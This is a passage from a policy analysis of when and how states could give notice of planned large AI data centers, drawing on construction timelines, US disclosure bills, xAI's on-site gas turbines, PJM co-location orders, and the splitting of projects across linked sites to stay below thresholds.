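| Chip order | Buyer and chipmaker | Yes, through a supplier's general order | Seldom, but the chips may go elsewhere |
| Ground-breaking | Anyone with satellite images | Hardly, if the rule defines it well | Seldom, though plans change |
| Building completion | Anyone with satellite images | To some extent, by leaving work unfinished | Very seldom |

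No known survey follows projects through all seven steps, so the last column is based on a few counts and individual cases. *Data Center Construction Trends 2025–2027*, from SynMax, a firm that sells construction data, reports that developers announced nearly 600 projects, totaling over 30 gigawatts, for 2026. SynMax now expects about 200 projects and 10 gigawatts. Archdesk's *Global AI Data Center Construction 2026* cites a similar ratio from the research firm Sightline Climate, which found that only about 5 of the 16 gigawatts due in 2026 were under construction. Both firms count delayed projects along with abandoned ones, so the share abandoned is lower than two-thirds. A notice based on an announced opening date would usually have the wrong date.

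Permits don't screen out every doubtful project. Bye explains in *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* that companies planning power plants often apply at several sites at once because they expect refusals. GlobeSt reports that the planning commission in Wilmington, Ohio, shelved an Amazon data center over unanswered questions.

A project that already has its approvals can stall and then recover under another owner. In June 2026 Crusoe said it had paused a data center in Wyoming after failing to win customers including Google (Collins, 2026, *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan to build a Wyoming data*). Crusoe then announced that Google had bought the site, with the approvals and the power plan complete. If the United States had given notice at the permit stage, it would have given the right location but the wrong owner. Removing the site from the list when Crusoe paused would have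 been a mistake.

Projects that have broken ground are more likely to change than to be abandoned. All seven Stargate sites in the United States showed active development in April 2026. By then, OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft had taken the adjacent 900 megawatts. A notice of the expansion would have listed the wrong user but about the right total capacity.

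Of the private milestones, a board decision is as hard to date from outside as the decision to build in the nuclear rule. Financing can come after construction has started, as it did in Abilene's second phase. Chip orders come even later on some projects. Chips usually arrive 3 to 12 months after they are ordered, so Oracle would have ordered its first Abilene chips between June 2024 and March 2025, after work on the site had begun.

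Building completion is easy to see but comes late. Epoch AI assumes by default that 150 days remain once the roof is complete, and two 60-day reporting periods would use up 120 of them. First power is also an unreliable milestone, because its lead time varies. At Abilene, it came in the same month as the first chips. At Hyperion, the power stations for a 1.8-gigawatt load were due to enter service on December 1, 2026, 13 months before the data center is due to open.

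That makes ground-breaking the best single milestone, provided the agreement defines it. At Abilene, Epoch AI's images show land clearing on May 31, 2024, while Crusoe (2025) dates the start of construction to June and W.Media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* (2025) dates it to July. The gap is wider at New Carlisle, where clearing began in February 2024 but DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) dates the start of construction to September. A builder who could choose between those dates could delay notice by seven months.

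The first clearing of land is a better construction milestone than the first foundation. Low-resolution satellite images are available roughly every three days, weather permitting, and cleared ground shows up well in them, while foundations are harder to make out. Epoch AI's entry for New Carlisle mentions several foundations on the expansion site in May 2026 but describes the same land as bare on June 3.

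Land clearing will raise some false alarms. At Lordstown, Ohio, the smallest of the Stargate sites, builders had cleared some land by April 2026, but no large data center was visible. The site is mainly a factory for AI servers. A state would have to wait for a planning document that confirmed the site's purpose before giving notice, or state in the notice that the purpose was uncertain.

### How American bills define a planned data center

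Three bills in the US Congress would make companies disclose data centers before they open. None requires the government to tell other states, but each must define when a plan is firm enough to report.

The earliest trigger is in the U.S. Senate's *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act*, or GRID Act, a bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It covers private companies that run a data center with a power demand of 20 megawatts or more, or that have "plans to own, operate, or maintain" one within five years. These companies would have to publish estimates of each planned site's use of electricity, water and other utilities for its first six years, and disclose any land they buy or lease to build or expand a data center.

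The bill doesn't define "plans" or "planned", so a company could say it was still studying its options. The land rule is firmer because a deed has a date, but an option to buy is arguably not yet an acquisition. A developer could hold one for two years and exercise it the week before construction began. The bill also lets the Energy Secretary set the deadline for disclosure.

The bill's best-known penalty, at least $1 million a day, is for breaking a separate rule that bars new data centers from drawing power from the grid. The disclosure rules have no penalty of their own. If the grid ban became law, grid connection requests would no longer give notice of new sites in the United States.

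Representative Eugene Vindman, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the Data Center Oversight Act in the House on October 29, 2026. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the federal Energy Information Administration would collect and publish information on existing and proposed data centers, including who owns them and how much energy they use. Companies that failed to report, or that gave incomplete or misleading information, could face fines of up to $1 million a day. With fines that high, a builder needs to know the day a site becomes "proposed". An application for a zoning change would give a clear date, unlike a conversation with a county official.

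Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) avoids the problem by setting its deadline at least 180 days before operations begin. By then, the operator of a site with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more would have to file estimates, including peak electricity demand, on-site generation and backup power, but not the number of chips. The bill would also override any nondisclosure agreement that prevented this, which would help a government collect the facts for a notice. Sites that the federal government owns and operates exclusively for itself are exempt, so the filings would not cover military data centers.

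The maximum fine under Warner's bill is $100,000 a day for a knowing violation. An operator who filed nothing for the whole 180 days would owe at most $18 million, less than half a percent of the $3.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates for Abilene's first building. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that the bill doesn't say which federal agency would collect the fine.

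None of the three bills is law. The GRID Act had made no recorded progress since its introduction on February 11, according to Congress.wiki's *GRID Act* (2026), and King & Spalding thought Warner's bill unlikely to pass in this Congress. All three lapse when the session ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. In California, however, Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven bills in September 2026 that, among other things, require data center developers to disclose energy and water use and undergo environmental review, according to *Cities get more say in data center development under new California laws* (Lawrence, 2026).

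### Twenty-four months, twelve months or 180 days

Whether a deadline is feasible depends on what the builder knows by that date. The table shows how far construction had progressed at each campus, counting back from the first chips at Abilene and from the first operating buildings elsewhere.

| Campus | 24 months before | 12 months before | 180 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 11 months before land clearing | 1 month after | 7 months after |
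| New Carlisle | 8 months before land clearing | 4 months after | 10 months after |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 6 months after land clearing | 18 months after | 24 months after |
| Hyperion | 12 months after land clearing | 24 months after | 30 months after |

Twenty-four months' notice is too long for a general rule. Crusoe would have had to report Abilene in June 2023, a year before it announced the project, when it may not have known the tenant, the chips or the number of buildings. Most of the notices filed that early would be for projects that are later delayed or cancelled. The rule would work for slow sites such as Hyperion, but the builder can't always tell in advance that a site will be slow.

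Twelve months' notice is feasible for all four, though only just at Abilene, and reporting would have to be quick. With 60 days for each of the two steps, other states would have had nine months' notice of Abilene and twelve of New Carlisle. With 15 days for each step, they would have had twelve months' notice of Abilene and fifteen of New Carlisle. Fifteen days is enough to send a form with a location, a size and an expected start date, and the builder can supply the details later.

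A deadline of 180 days is easy to meet, since all four campuses were well into construction by then. It still leaves time to ask questions and perhaps to install meters in the first hall. But it depends on a date that only the builder can forecast, and forecasts change a lot. Epoch AI's earlier *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* projected that Hyperion would exceed 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now projects January 2028. The forecast for Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio moved later instead. In January 2026, GlobeSt relayed a projection of over 1,360 megawatts by late that year. By October, Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* projected 1,022 megawatts of IT power for the third quarter of 2028, which is probably about the same facility power almost two years later.

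The two approaches work best together. Notice would be due at land clearing, which would usually give about a year's warning, and no AI chips could start running until 180 days after the notice. A builder as fast as xAI was with its first Colossus would have to give notice about two months before breaking ground or leave the finished hall idle for about two months. Sending the form early costs almost nothing, while each idle month would cost about $65 million if a building like Abilene's first loses its $3.9 billion value evenly over five years.

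The waiting period would also make violations easy to prove, because anyone who learned the opening date could count back to the day notice was due, as under the older nuclear rule.

### Expansions

A rule that requires notice only when a site first breaks ground would miss much of the capacity at the biggest campuses. Three-quarters of Abilene's capacity came from the second phase. New Carlisle has 1,037 megawatts of IT power, and 14 more buildings should add 888 megawatts by March 2028. Fairwater Wisconsin began on 315 acres. Microsoft has since secured approval for another 1,000 acres and 15 more buildings, and Epoch AI projects that the site's IT power will grow from 369 to 2,263 megawatts.

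A notice requirement triggered by ground-breaking would have missed Prometheus even more completely. The site began as a conventional data center in 2017, and Meta shifted it toward AI in early 2025. Meta has since expanded it with ordinary buildings, weatherproof tents, and rented space in other companies' data centers. A notice filed at ground-breaking in the 2010s would have described a conventional data center, and Meta could rent space without breaking ground.

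The American bills cover expansion unevenly. The GRID Act's land rule mentions it but requires disclosure only when a company buys or leases land, so under this rule a company could expand on land it already holds without disclosing it. Warner's bill requires estimates for the first year of operation and annual reports after that. Had it applied to New Carlisle, the first estimate would have covered the year to June 2026. Use by the 14 buildings expected in March 2028 would not have to appear until the 2028 report, due at the end of 2029, although a power contract might reveal the buildings sooner.

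An agreement should therefore require a new notice when an expansion first takes a site above the threshold, and again whenever the site has added a set amount since its last notice. If the threshold and the set amount were both 100 megawatts of IT power, Abilene's second phase would have needed a notice in March 2025. Additions have to be counted cumulatively, because otherwise a builder could add 90 megawatts every year and never report again. Rented and refitted halls should count from the day AI chips start running in them.

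The warning for an expansion can be as long as for a new site. Amazon applied in May 2026 for the air permit covering New Carlisle's next 14 buildings, 22 months before Epoch AI expects them to start operating. For tents and rented halls, where there may be no permit or construction to observe, the warning would have to come from the 180-day wait.

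## xAI in Memphis and power generated on site

A rule that requires notice when builders clear land would have missed xAI's first Colossus cluster, because xAI put it in a former Electrolux appliance factory in South Memphis, Tennessee. xAI also ran the chips partly on its own gas turbines because the full grid connection wasn't ready.

### The first Colossus cluster

Elon Musk, xAI's founder, announced that training began on July 22, 2024, and that 100,000 H100s were online around September 1, after 122 days of work, which implies that work started around May 2. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) dates the first operations to June 2024. That date would shorten the lead times below by several weeks, but it may refer to activity at the site rather than the first chips.

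A cluster of this size needs about 153 megawatts. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal company that generates most of the region's electricity, did not approve 150 megawatts for the site until November 2024. By August of that year, a gas main built by xAI was already feeding turbines there, and the county health department said the turbines needed no air permit, according to Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024).

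The number of turbines grew to as many as 35, with a capacity of 421 megawatts, according to a count by the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project, cited in *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center*. At an efficiency of 40%, that is about three and a half times the Espoo Convention's threshold for combustion plants. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that the county maintained the turbines needed no permit, despite a longstanding federal policy that they do. On July 2, 2025, the county permitted 15 of them, totaling 247 megawatts, until January 2027. *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* (Belanger, 2025) reports that images showed 24 on the site at the time.

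| Possible trigger | Date | Compared with the first chips (July 22, 2024) | Compared with the full cluster (September 1, 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of work in the factory | About May 2, 2024 | 81 days before | 122 days before |
| Public announcement | June 5, 2024 | 47 days before | 88 days before |
| Approval of 150 megawatts from the grid | November 2024 | More than 100 days after | More than 60 days after |
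| Air permit | July 2, 2025 | 345 days after | 304 days after |
| Land clearing | Never | | |

The date when xAI applied for grid power is not publicly known. A threshold based on computing capacity might not have helped either, because the cluster's capacity in 16-bit arithmetic was just below the threshold in the US reporting order.

Only the start of work and the announcement came before the first chips. Two reporting steps of 60 days each would have taken longer than the time between either event and the first chips, so other states would have had no advance warning. With 15 days for each step, they would have had 51 days' warning if the reporting period began at the start of work, or 17 if it began at the announcement.

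Under a 180-day wait between notice and operation, xAI would have had to give notice by January 24 to start training on July 22.

An agreement should therefore treat the start of work to fit out an existing building for AI chips the same way as land clearing. Satellite images can't show work inside a factory, so the rule also needs to cover events that leave a paper record, such as the purchase or lease of the building, a building permit or an order for cooling equipment.

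### Colossus 2 and the turbines in Mississippi

xAI built its second large data center, Colossus 2, in Memphis too, but put the power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The best record of the plant's first months is NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which the civil rights organisation filed in federal court that April. It includes emails between the regulator, xAI and xAI's consultants.

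On July 25, 2025, xAI told Mississippi's environmental regulator that it planned to generate power with turbines. The regulator replied four days later in its *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025). It treated the turbines as mobile because they would stay on trailers, and as temporary because each would be on the site for less than 12 months, so it required no air permit. Three turbines were on the site by August 1.

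The plan grew from 16 turbines in August to 18 in September and 27 in December. By June 2026 there were 57, according to court filings cited in Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). In July, xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI, agreed with the regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027, according to Nguyen's *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (2026). SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center* (2026) reports that the company had shut off the first 11 by the end of August.

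In March 2026, Mississippi issued xAI an air permit for 41 permanent turbines with 1.2 gigawatts of capacity. Colossus 2 was already running on about 20 turbines, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the board upheld the permit in November.

A thermal image from October 31, 2025, shows at least nine turbines running. The regulator had known of the plan for 98 days by then, but the air permit was still at least four months away. A notice rule tied to the air permit would have given no warning, while one tied to the first written contact with a regulator would have given about three months.

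*xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled on October 30, 2026, that the turbines don't qualify as mobile sources and so aren't exempt from permits. If higher courts agree, builders will have to apply before they install turbines like these, and air permits will become a much earlier trigger for notice. But an agreement shouldn't depend on whether one country's courts count turbines on trailers as mobile sources.

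Fines may not change a builder's behaviour much. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million a year. That is less than the estimated cost of leaving a building like the first one at Abilene idle for a month. The total would be far higher if the court counted each turbine as a separate violation.

The US government also asked the court in June to dismiss the suit, supporting its motion with a declaration from the Pentagon, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The court refused on October 19. A government that considers a data center important for defence may be reluctant to enforce the rules that would produce records of it, so the parties to an agreement can't assume that such records will exist.

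Outsiders could at least count the turbines, the larger of which are about 100 feet long. Satellite images showed 27 on three dates between February and April 2026. The models at Southaven produce 13 to 25 megawatts each, so a foreign analyst who couldn't tell them apart would estimate a total capacity of 351 to 675 megawatts. The complaint puts it at at least 495 megawatts.

### Three forms of on-site generation

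| Form | What the grid operator knows | Other records |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary turbines until the grid arrives, as at Colossus 1 | The builder's request for its later supply | Rental contracts, gas supply contract, perhaps an air permit |
| A permanent plant beside a site with a grid connection | The power the site wants from the grid, and usually the plant's details | Air permit, gas supply contract, turbine orders |
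| A fully isolated system | Nothing | Air permit, gas supply contract, turbine orders |

The gas supply contract is the most useful of the private records because the volume of gas limits how much electricity the plant can produce. A 500-megawatt plant with an efficiency of 40% burns roughly 100 million cubic feet a day at full output. The supplier has to know this volume before it sizes the pipe, but other states would learn it only if the law made someone report it.

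Turbine orders can give years of warning for the largest models, which have long waiting lists. They give little warning for trailer-mounted units. xAI had three on the site a week after it first wrote to the regulator. A buyer with several sites can also wait until after ordering to decide where the turbines will go. Solar panels with batteries don't need gas and generally don't need an air permit, so an isolated site that used them would leave even fewer records.

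The United States has no known official count of planned on-site generation. The Energy Information Administration's annual survey of generators includes planned ones, but only at plants connected to a grid. In the PJM region, which covers much of the eastern United States, studies had been requested by November 2024 for nearly 8.5 gigawatts of proposed data centers and other large loads beside power plants, according to Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM*. Many of these projects may never be built.

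The Southaven permit gives a firmer figure for 2026, 1.2 gigawatts. E&E News quotes SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, promising the same amount for every additional data center. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that Musk announced two more there in late October. If SpaceX keeps the promise, it would generate 3.6 gigawatts for three data centers. That is 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects all AI data centers in the United States to need by late 2027.

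### The federal orders on the PJM region

PJM runs the grid for more than 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. On December 18, 2025, the federal regulator FERC found that PJM's rules for co-located data centers, which connect directly to a power plant, were unclear and ordered PJM to rewrite them, according to FERC's fact sheet.

Under the order, a co-located data center can take ordinary grid service, a temporary version of it until new lines are ready, or one of two services that limit how much it draws, one firm and one that PJM can interrupt. The law firm Foley says a site that gets most of its power from its own plant can reserve less from the grid and may avoid expensive upgrades and long delays.

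FERC's follow-up order of June 18, 2026, lets a customer reserve any amount of the interruptible service, including zero, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026). A 500-megawatt data center could therefore reserve nothing and count as zero under a treaty threshold based on reserved grid power.

The same order limits *netting*, which is when a customer subtracts the load its own plant serves from the load PJM charges it for. PJM used to allow this without limit. In its *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), FERC capped it at 50 megawatts for each electrical location:

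load PJM counts = total load − load served by the site's own plant, up to 50 megawatts

If a 140-megawatt data center gets 130 megawatts from its own plant, PJM would have counted 10 megawatts under the old rule and counts 90 under the new one. A treaty with a 100-megawatt threshold would still not cover this site if it copied PJM's method.

PJM had wanted to apply the limit to the plant's rated capacity and to bar anyone above it from netting at all. FERC objected that a customer with 50 megawatts could then net everything, while one with 50.1 could net nothing, even though their effects on the grid are almost the same. That reasoning makes sense for charges, which can rise gradually. But a duty to give notice needs a cutoff, so a treaty will always treat some nearly identical sites differently.

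The orders should produce some useful records. An owner who wants to supply a co-located data center from an existing plant must publicly notify PJM and identify the customer that will take grid service, though that customer may be a utility rather than the data center's operator. Builders who want secrecy can lawfully avoid this record if the owner disconnects the plant from the grid and supplies the data center in isolation, but they then have no backup from the grid.

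PJM proposed to start the new services in June 2029, and FERC asked it to consider an earlier date. In November 2026 PJM also proposed to study requests from large loads and from power plants in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). If FERC approves, PJM could review a data center and its power plant together, which would make it easier for the government to add up a site's power.

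### The DATA Act and isolated systems

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the *Decentralized Access to Technology Alternatives Act of 2026* (2026), or DATA Act, on January 7. It would exempt isolated power systems from federal electricity regulation, including the rules on rates, reliability and grid connection. Senator Cotton's office (2026) presents it as a way for data centers and factories to build their own power supply without affecting existing grids. The House of Representatives has a companion bill, and neither is law.

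To qualify for the exemption, a system must be new, serve only new loads and have no connection to any other power network, even for backup. It would lose the exemption as soon as it connected to one. Neither Memphis site would have qualified, since both use the grid.

The bill would make notice harder mainly because it exempts these systems from regulation on matters under FERC or the Energy Secretary, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The Energy Information Administration is part of the Energy Department, so a builder could argue that it no longer had to answer the agency's surveys about its power plant. Air permits would probably still be required, because they come under the Environmental Protection Agency and the states. The bill also lets builders run cables along public roads, and limits the review of that work to how they restore the ground and prepare for storms. A local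 office would have the application but couldn't use the review to ask what the power was for.

If Congress also passed the GRID Act, the Senate bill that would bar new data centers from drawing grid power, the effect on notice would be worse. All new data centers would need their own power supply, and those with isolated systems could claim the exemption. The United States would then need a separate reporting law to keep any treaty promise about these sites.

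### Counting all the power available to a site

The obvious remedy is to count all the power a data center can use, whatever its source:

power available = grid supply + on-site generation + supply from plants elsewhere

This method would have given a total of 150 + 421 = 571 megawatts for Colossus 1 in 2025. For Colossus 2, it would have included the Southaven turbines, which a count limited to the Memphis property would have missed. It also covers the 140-megawatt site in the PJM example and any isolated system above the threshold.

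Adding grid power and on-site generation together overstates the computing at sites with full backup, because the grid and the generators can each run the whole data center. A site that needs 60 megawatts and has 60 megawatts of backup would count as 120. An agreement could leave out emergency generators, as FERC does, but it should exclude only those whose permits limit them to emergencies and short tests. Memphis Flyer describes the 15 turbines that the county permitted in 2025 as backup for Colossus 1, even though xAI had used turbines there as a main source of power. If the rule had left out everything described as backup, a threshold of 200 megawatts would have missed the site.

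The agreement also has to specify how to rate a turbine, because the rating can decide whether an expansion needs a new notice. The Memphis permit implies about 16.5 megawatts for each SMT-130, while the Southaven complaint lists the same model at 13. At Southaven, xAI's consultant gave 400.5 megawatts for the first 18 turbines, and the complaint gives at least 495 for all 27, an increase of 94.5. But the complaint's ratings for the nine added turbines total at least 135 megawatts. If every additional 100 megawatts required a new notice, xAI could have used the 94.5 figure to avoid one. The manufacturer's rating under standard conditions would be simple to apply and hard to dispute.

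To count all the power a data center uses, a government needs more than a utility's list. It needs a law requiring the operator to report every source, even turbines owned by a subsidiary or a rental company. One national office has to collect the figures, because the records may be held in different places, as when Tennessee had the data center and Mississippi had the power plant. The office also needs the right to ask gas suppliers and turbine rental companies for their records, so that it can check the operator's report.

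The operator should report a power source when it signs the contract, since a turbine on a trailer can arrive within days. It should also report the most power it plans to have, and update the figure whenever the plan changes. For isolated sites, these reports may be the only notice the government gets.

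## Microsoft's linked Fairwater sites and splitting below a threshold

A government that counts all the power available to a site must also decide which buildings belong to the site. Microsoft owns the chips in two very large AI data centers, Fairwater Wisconsin and Fairwater Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* Microsoft says they work as a single system. A builder could similarly split a project into sites that each fall below a notice threshold.

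### Two sites, one system

Epoch AI estimates that Fairwater Wisconsin, in the village of Mount Pleasant, had 369 megawatts of IT power and 446,000 H100-equivalents in July 2026, all in one building. Fairwater Atlanta, in Fayetteville, Georgia, had 636 megawatts and 769,000 H100-equivalents in four buildings. Together they had 1,005 megawatts and about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If the two counted as one data center, only xAI's Colossus 2 would have more computing capacity.

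A dedicated fiber-optic network, which Microsoft calls its AI WAN (wide area network), connects them. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* puts the network at 120,000 miles of fiber and quotes a company manager, Alistair Speirs, describing "a network of sites supporting that one job". Microsoft announced this in November 2025, five months before the Wisconsin site opened, and did not name a model trained at both sites. The announcement is therefore better evidence of how Microsoft designed the sites than of how it has used them.

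Microsoft chose a distant second site because of land and power. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) says large training jobs are outgrowing what a single facility can supply. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives other ordinary reasons to divide a project. Grid connection requests above 200 megawatts have taken more than 55 months in the United States, and utilities hesitate to build for one huge customer that might go bankrupt. The most spare capacity Epoch AI found at any American gas plant was about 800 megawatts. Dividing a project therefore does not prove bad faith, and a rule on divided projects should apply whatever the builder's motive.

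### What dividing a training job costs

In the simplest method, each site holds a full copy of the model and works through its own share of the training data. After each step, the sites exchange their corrections to the model. The exchange takes roughly:

exchange time = distance × 5 microseconds per kilometre + data to send ÷ bandwidth

A signal needs around 6 milliseconds to travel the 700 miles (about 1,130 kilometres) from Wisconsin to Atlanta. Bandwidth is a bigger problem than this delay, which is very short compared with a training step that takes several seconds.

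Epoch AI analyzed an extreme case, a 10-gigawatt run training a 72-trillion-parameter model at 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometre network. At 16 bits per parameter, the corrections exchanged at each step total 1.15 quadrillion bits, which take 0.19 seconds to send at 6 quadrillion bits per second. Signal delay raises this to about 0.22 seconds, compared with 4.8 seconds for the step itself, so a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The network would need 30 times the bandwidth of a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that it would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centers.

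Companies have already split training runs across data centers. Google used several to train Gemini Ultra, according to IFP, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as trained at many sites. Epoch AI reports that NVIDIA tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centers 1,000 kilometres apart.

Newer methods need far less bandwidth because the sites work independently for longer between exchanges. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) compares a newer method with the ordinary one for a small, 5-billion-parameter model trained across two data centers. To keep the chips busy 90% of the time with one-second steps, the ordinary method needs 183 gigabits per second and the newer one needs 3. If its steps took equally long, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 200 times as much bandwidth, which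 is roughly 37,000 gigabits per second with the ordinary method and 600 with the newer one.

The saving comes with a loss of performance. With an earlier version of this method, dividing a training run among eight groups of chips reduced performance about as much as losing a third of the computing power, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Projects that pool computers over the ordinary internet have trained models with about a thousandth of the computing power used for the leading models, and Epoch AI doesn't expect them to catch up this decade.

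Reinforcement learning is easier to divide between sites, since one can generate attempts at a task while another updates the model. In a test in *TensorHub* (2026), each chip at the generating site at first waited 7.8 seconds for an updated model. With better software, only the first two chips had to wait for the long-distance transfer, and they waited 2.5 seconds. Some other tests are still tiny, such as one in *GeoPipe* (2025) that used 64 Huawei chips in three data centers.

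Dividing a job among a few large sites is therefore practical now for a company with its own fiber. The cost would not deter a builder with a strong reason to stay below a threshold.

### Whether the largest jobs still fit on one site

In November 2025, Epoch AI thought companies probably wouldn't need to divide their largest training runs between sites for at least two years. It expected the largest run in late 2027 to need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and Fairwater Wisconsin to have twice that. But it said it was far from clear that companies would keep to single sites.

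Epoch AI has not withdrawn this view, but its newer projections leave a much smaller margin. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) projected that Fairwater Wisconsin would be fully open by September 2027. Epoch AI now projects that the site will have 889,000 H100-equivalents from February 2027 and will not reach 4.5 million until May 2028. In its June 2026 projections, only QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa passes 2.5 million before the end of 2027, with 3.5 million in mid-November. Meta's Hyperion follows in January 2028. A company without access to either site might have to divide a run of that size or make it smaller.

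Companies still usually trained models at a single site in 2026. Epoch AI called training clusters that span several campuses "uncommon today" and said companies had demonstrated them only at smaller scales than the leading training runs. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*.

An agreement could change builders' preference for big sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state breaking a ban may spread its training run over many smaller sites, perhaps with 5,000 chips each. The present preference is therefore weak evidence of how builders would behave under a treaty.

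### Three projects and a 100-megawatt threshold

Suppose an agreement requires notice of any facility with 100 megawatts of IT power, and three projects are under way in one country:

- A company builds a 300-megawatt campus on its own land.
- Four property companies each put up an 80-megawatt building on adjoining plots. One AI company rents all four, installs its own chips and connects the buildings.
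- A company builds four 80-megawatt sites in different regions and links them by fiber.

Whether each project needs a notice depends on what the agreement counts as one facility.

| What counts together | 300-megawatt campus | Four adjoining buildings | Four linked regional sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location: all buildings within 10 kilometres | Yes | Yes, 320 megawatts | No |
| Ownership: neighbouring buildings with the same owner | Yes | No | No |
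| Network: all sites linked to run one job | Yes | Yes | Yes, 320 megawatts |
| National total: all sites where a company has its chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At Abilene's ratio of computing to power, 320 megawatts would support almost 400,000 H100-equivalents. An ownership rule would miss that much computing twice.

The building's owner is the wrong party to count by. The developer QTS built Fairwater Atlanta, and Microsoft is its tenant. Two more buildings are under construction on the same campus, and Epoch AI doesn't know who will use them. A rule that counts by the owner or operator of the chips would cover the adjoining buildings in the example, though the tenant may not sign its lease until after construction starts.

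Location is easier to check, and a government can apply a location rule before anyone knows the tenants. But the rule will sometimes group unrelated companies together. In Northern Virginia, a 10-kilometre circle could include dozens of data centers. An agreement could count neighbouring buildings together by default, unless the builders show that the buildings have different users and no shared network.

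The network rule covers all three projects, but it is hard to apply. Microsoft says its network connects the Fairwater sites to its older supercomputers and the rest of its cloud data centers, so all of them might count as one facility. Companies can also link sites years after building them. And because newer training methods need less bandwidth, a cutoff based on link speed, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, will become less reliable. Planned links, like network speed in the US rule, are more useful as a detail in the notice than as a test for requiring one.

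A national total catches the regional sites without any test of the distance or cables between them. It fails if the builder uses four companies that look independent or puts the four sites in four countries.

### How courts have treated divided projects

EU law requires environmental assessments for large projects, and member states may set size thresholds for many project types. Ireland set its threshold for peat extraction at 50 hectares. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice noted that no Irish peat project had undergone an assessment, although the industry had grown and bogs were disappearing. The court ruled that a state exceeds its discretion if it sets thresholds without considering the combined effect of many small projects.

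*Commission v Spain* (2004) concerned a 13-kilometre section of the railway between Valencia and Tarragona. Spain argued that so short a section was not a long-distance line and needed no assessment. The court replied that a state could then escape the law by dividing any long line into short sections. *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA* (2008) concerned Madrid's ring road, which the city rebuilt as a series of separate projects. The court told Spanish judges to consider whether the projects should be treated together because of their proximity, similarities and interactions.

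The four adjoining buildings would clearly count as one project under those criteria, whoever owned them. The regional sites are similar and interact but are far apart, so the railway ruling is the closer precedent. Judges applied these criteria after the fact, sometimes years later, which is a weakness in a model for advance notice because a builder has to know before breaking ground whether to give it.

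US air pollution rules use a more mechanical test, which treats several sources as one if they belong to the same industrial group, stand on contiguous or adjacent land, and are under common control. The regional sites would count separately because they are not adjacent. Whether the adjoining buildings count as one source would depend on control, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has since 2018 taken to mean the power to make decisions that affect a site's air pollution duties. A tenant that runs the generators might have that power, while one that only rents space might not.

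*Summit Petroleum v. EPA* (2012) was a dispute over the meaning of "adjacent". Summit's gas plant in Michigan emitted just under the threshold of 100 tons a year. About 100 wells, up to eight miles away, fed the plant. The EPA counted the plant and wells together because they depended on each other. A federal appeals court ruled against the EPA, two to one, holding that "adjacent" refers to physical distance. An AI agreement meant to combine distant sites because they work together will therefore have to say so expressly.

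### Clustering below thresholds

Companies adjust their size to regulatory thresholds. In Spain, firms with more than €6 million in revenue face closer monitoring by a special tax office, but their tax rates don't change at that point. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found more firms than expected reporting revenue just below the line. This closely parallels a notice threshold because the firms were avoiding scrutiny.

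Developers also size energy projects to fall just below thresholds set in megawatts. In England, solar farms above 50 megawatts used to need consent from the national government instead of the local council, and developers proposed many at 49.9. The government raised the threshold to 100 megawatts at the end of 2025, partly for this reason. In California, data centers whose backup generators supply between 50 and 100 megawatts can seek an exemption from full state licensing as power plants. Laurelwood in Santa Clara and Great Oaks South in San Jose both applied at 99 megawatts.

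Some clustering below a threshold comes from misreported size. France has an excess of firms with 49 employees because many legal duties begin at 50. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010) found that the excess was much smaller in payroll records than in tax returns, which suggests that some firms had misstated their size. Other states should therefore check a data center's reported 99 megawatts against its cooling equipment.

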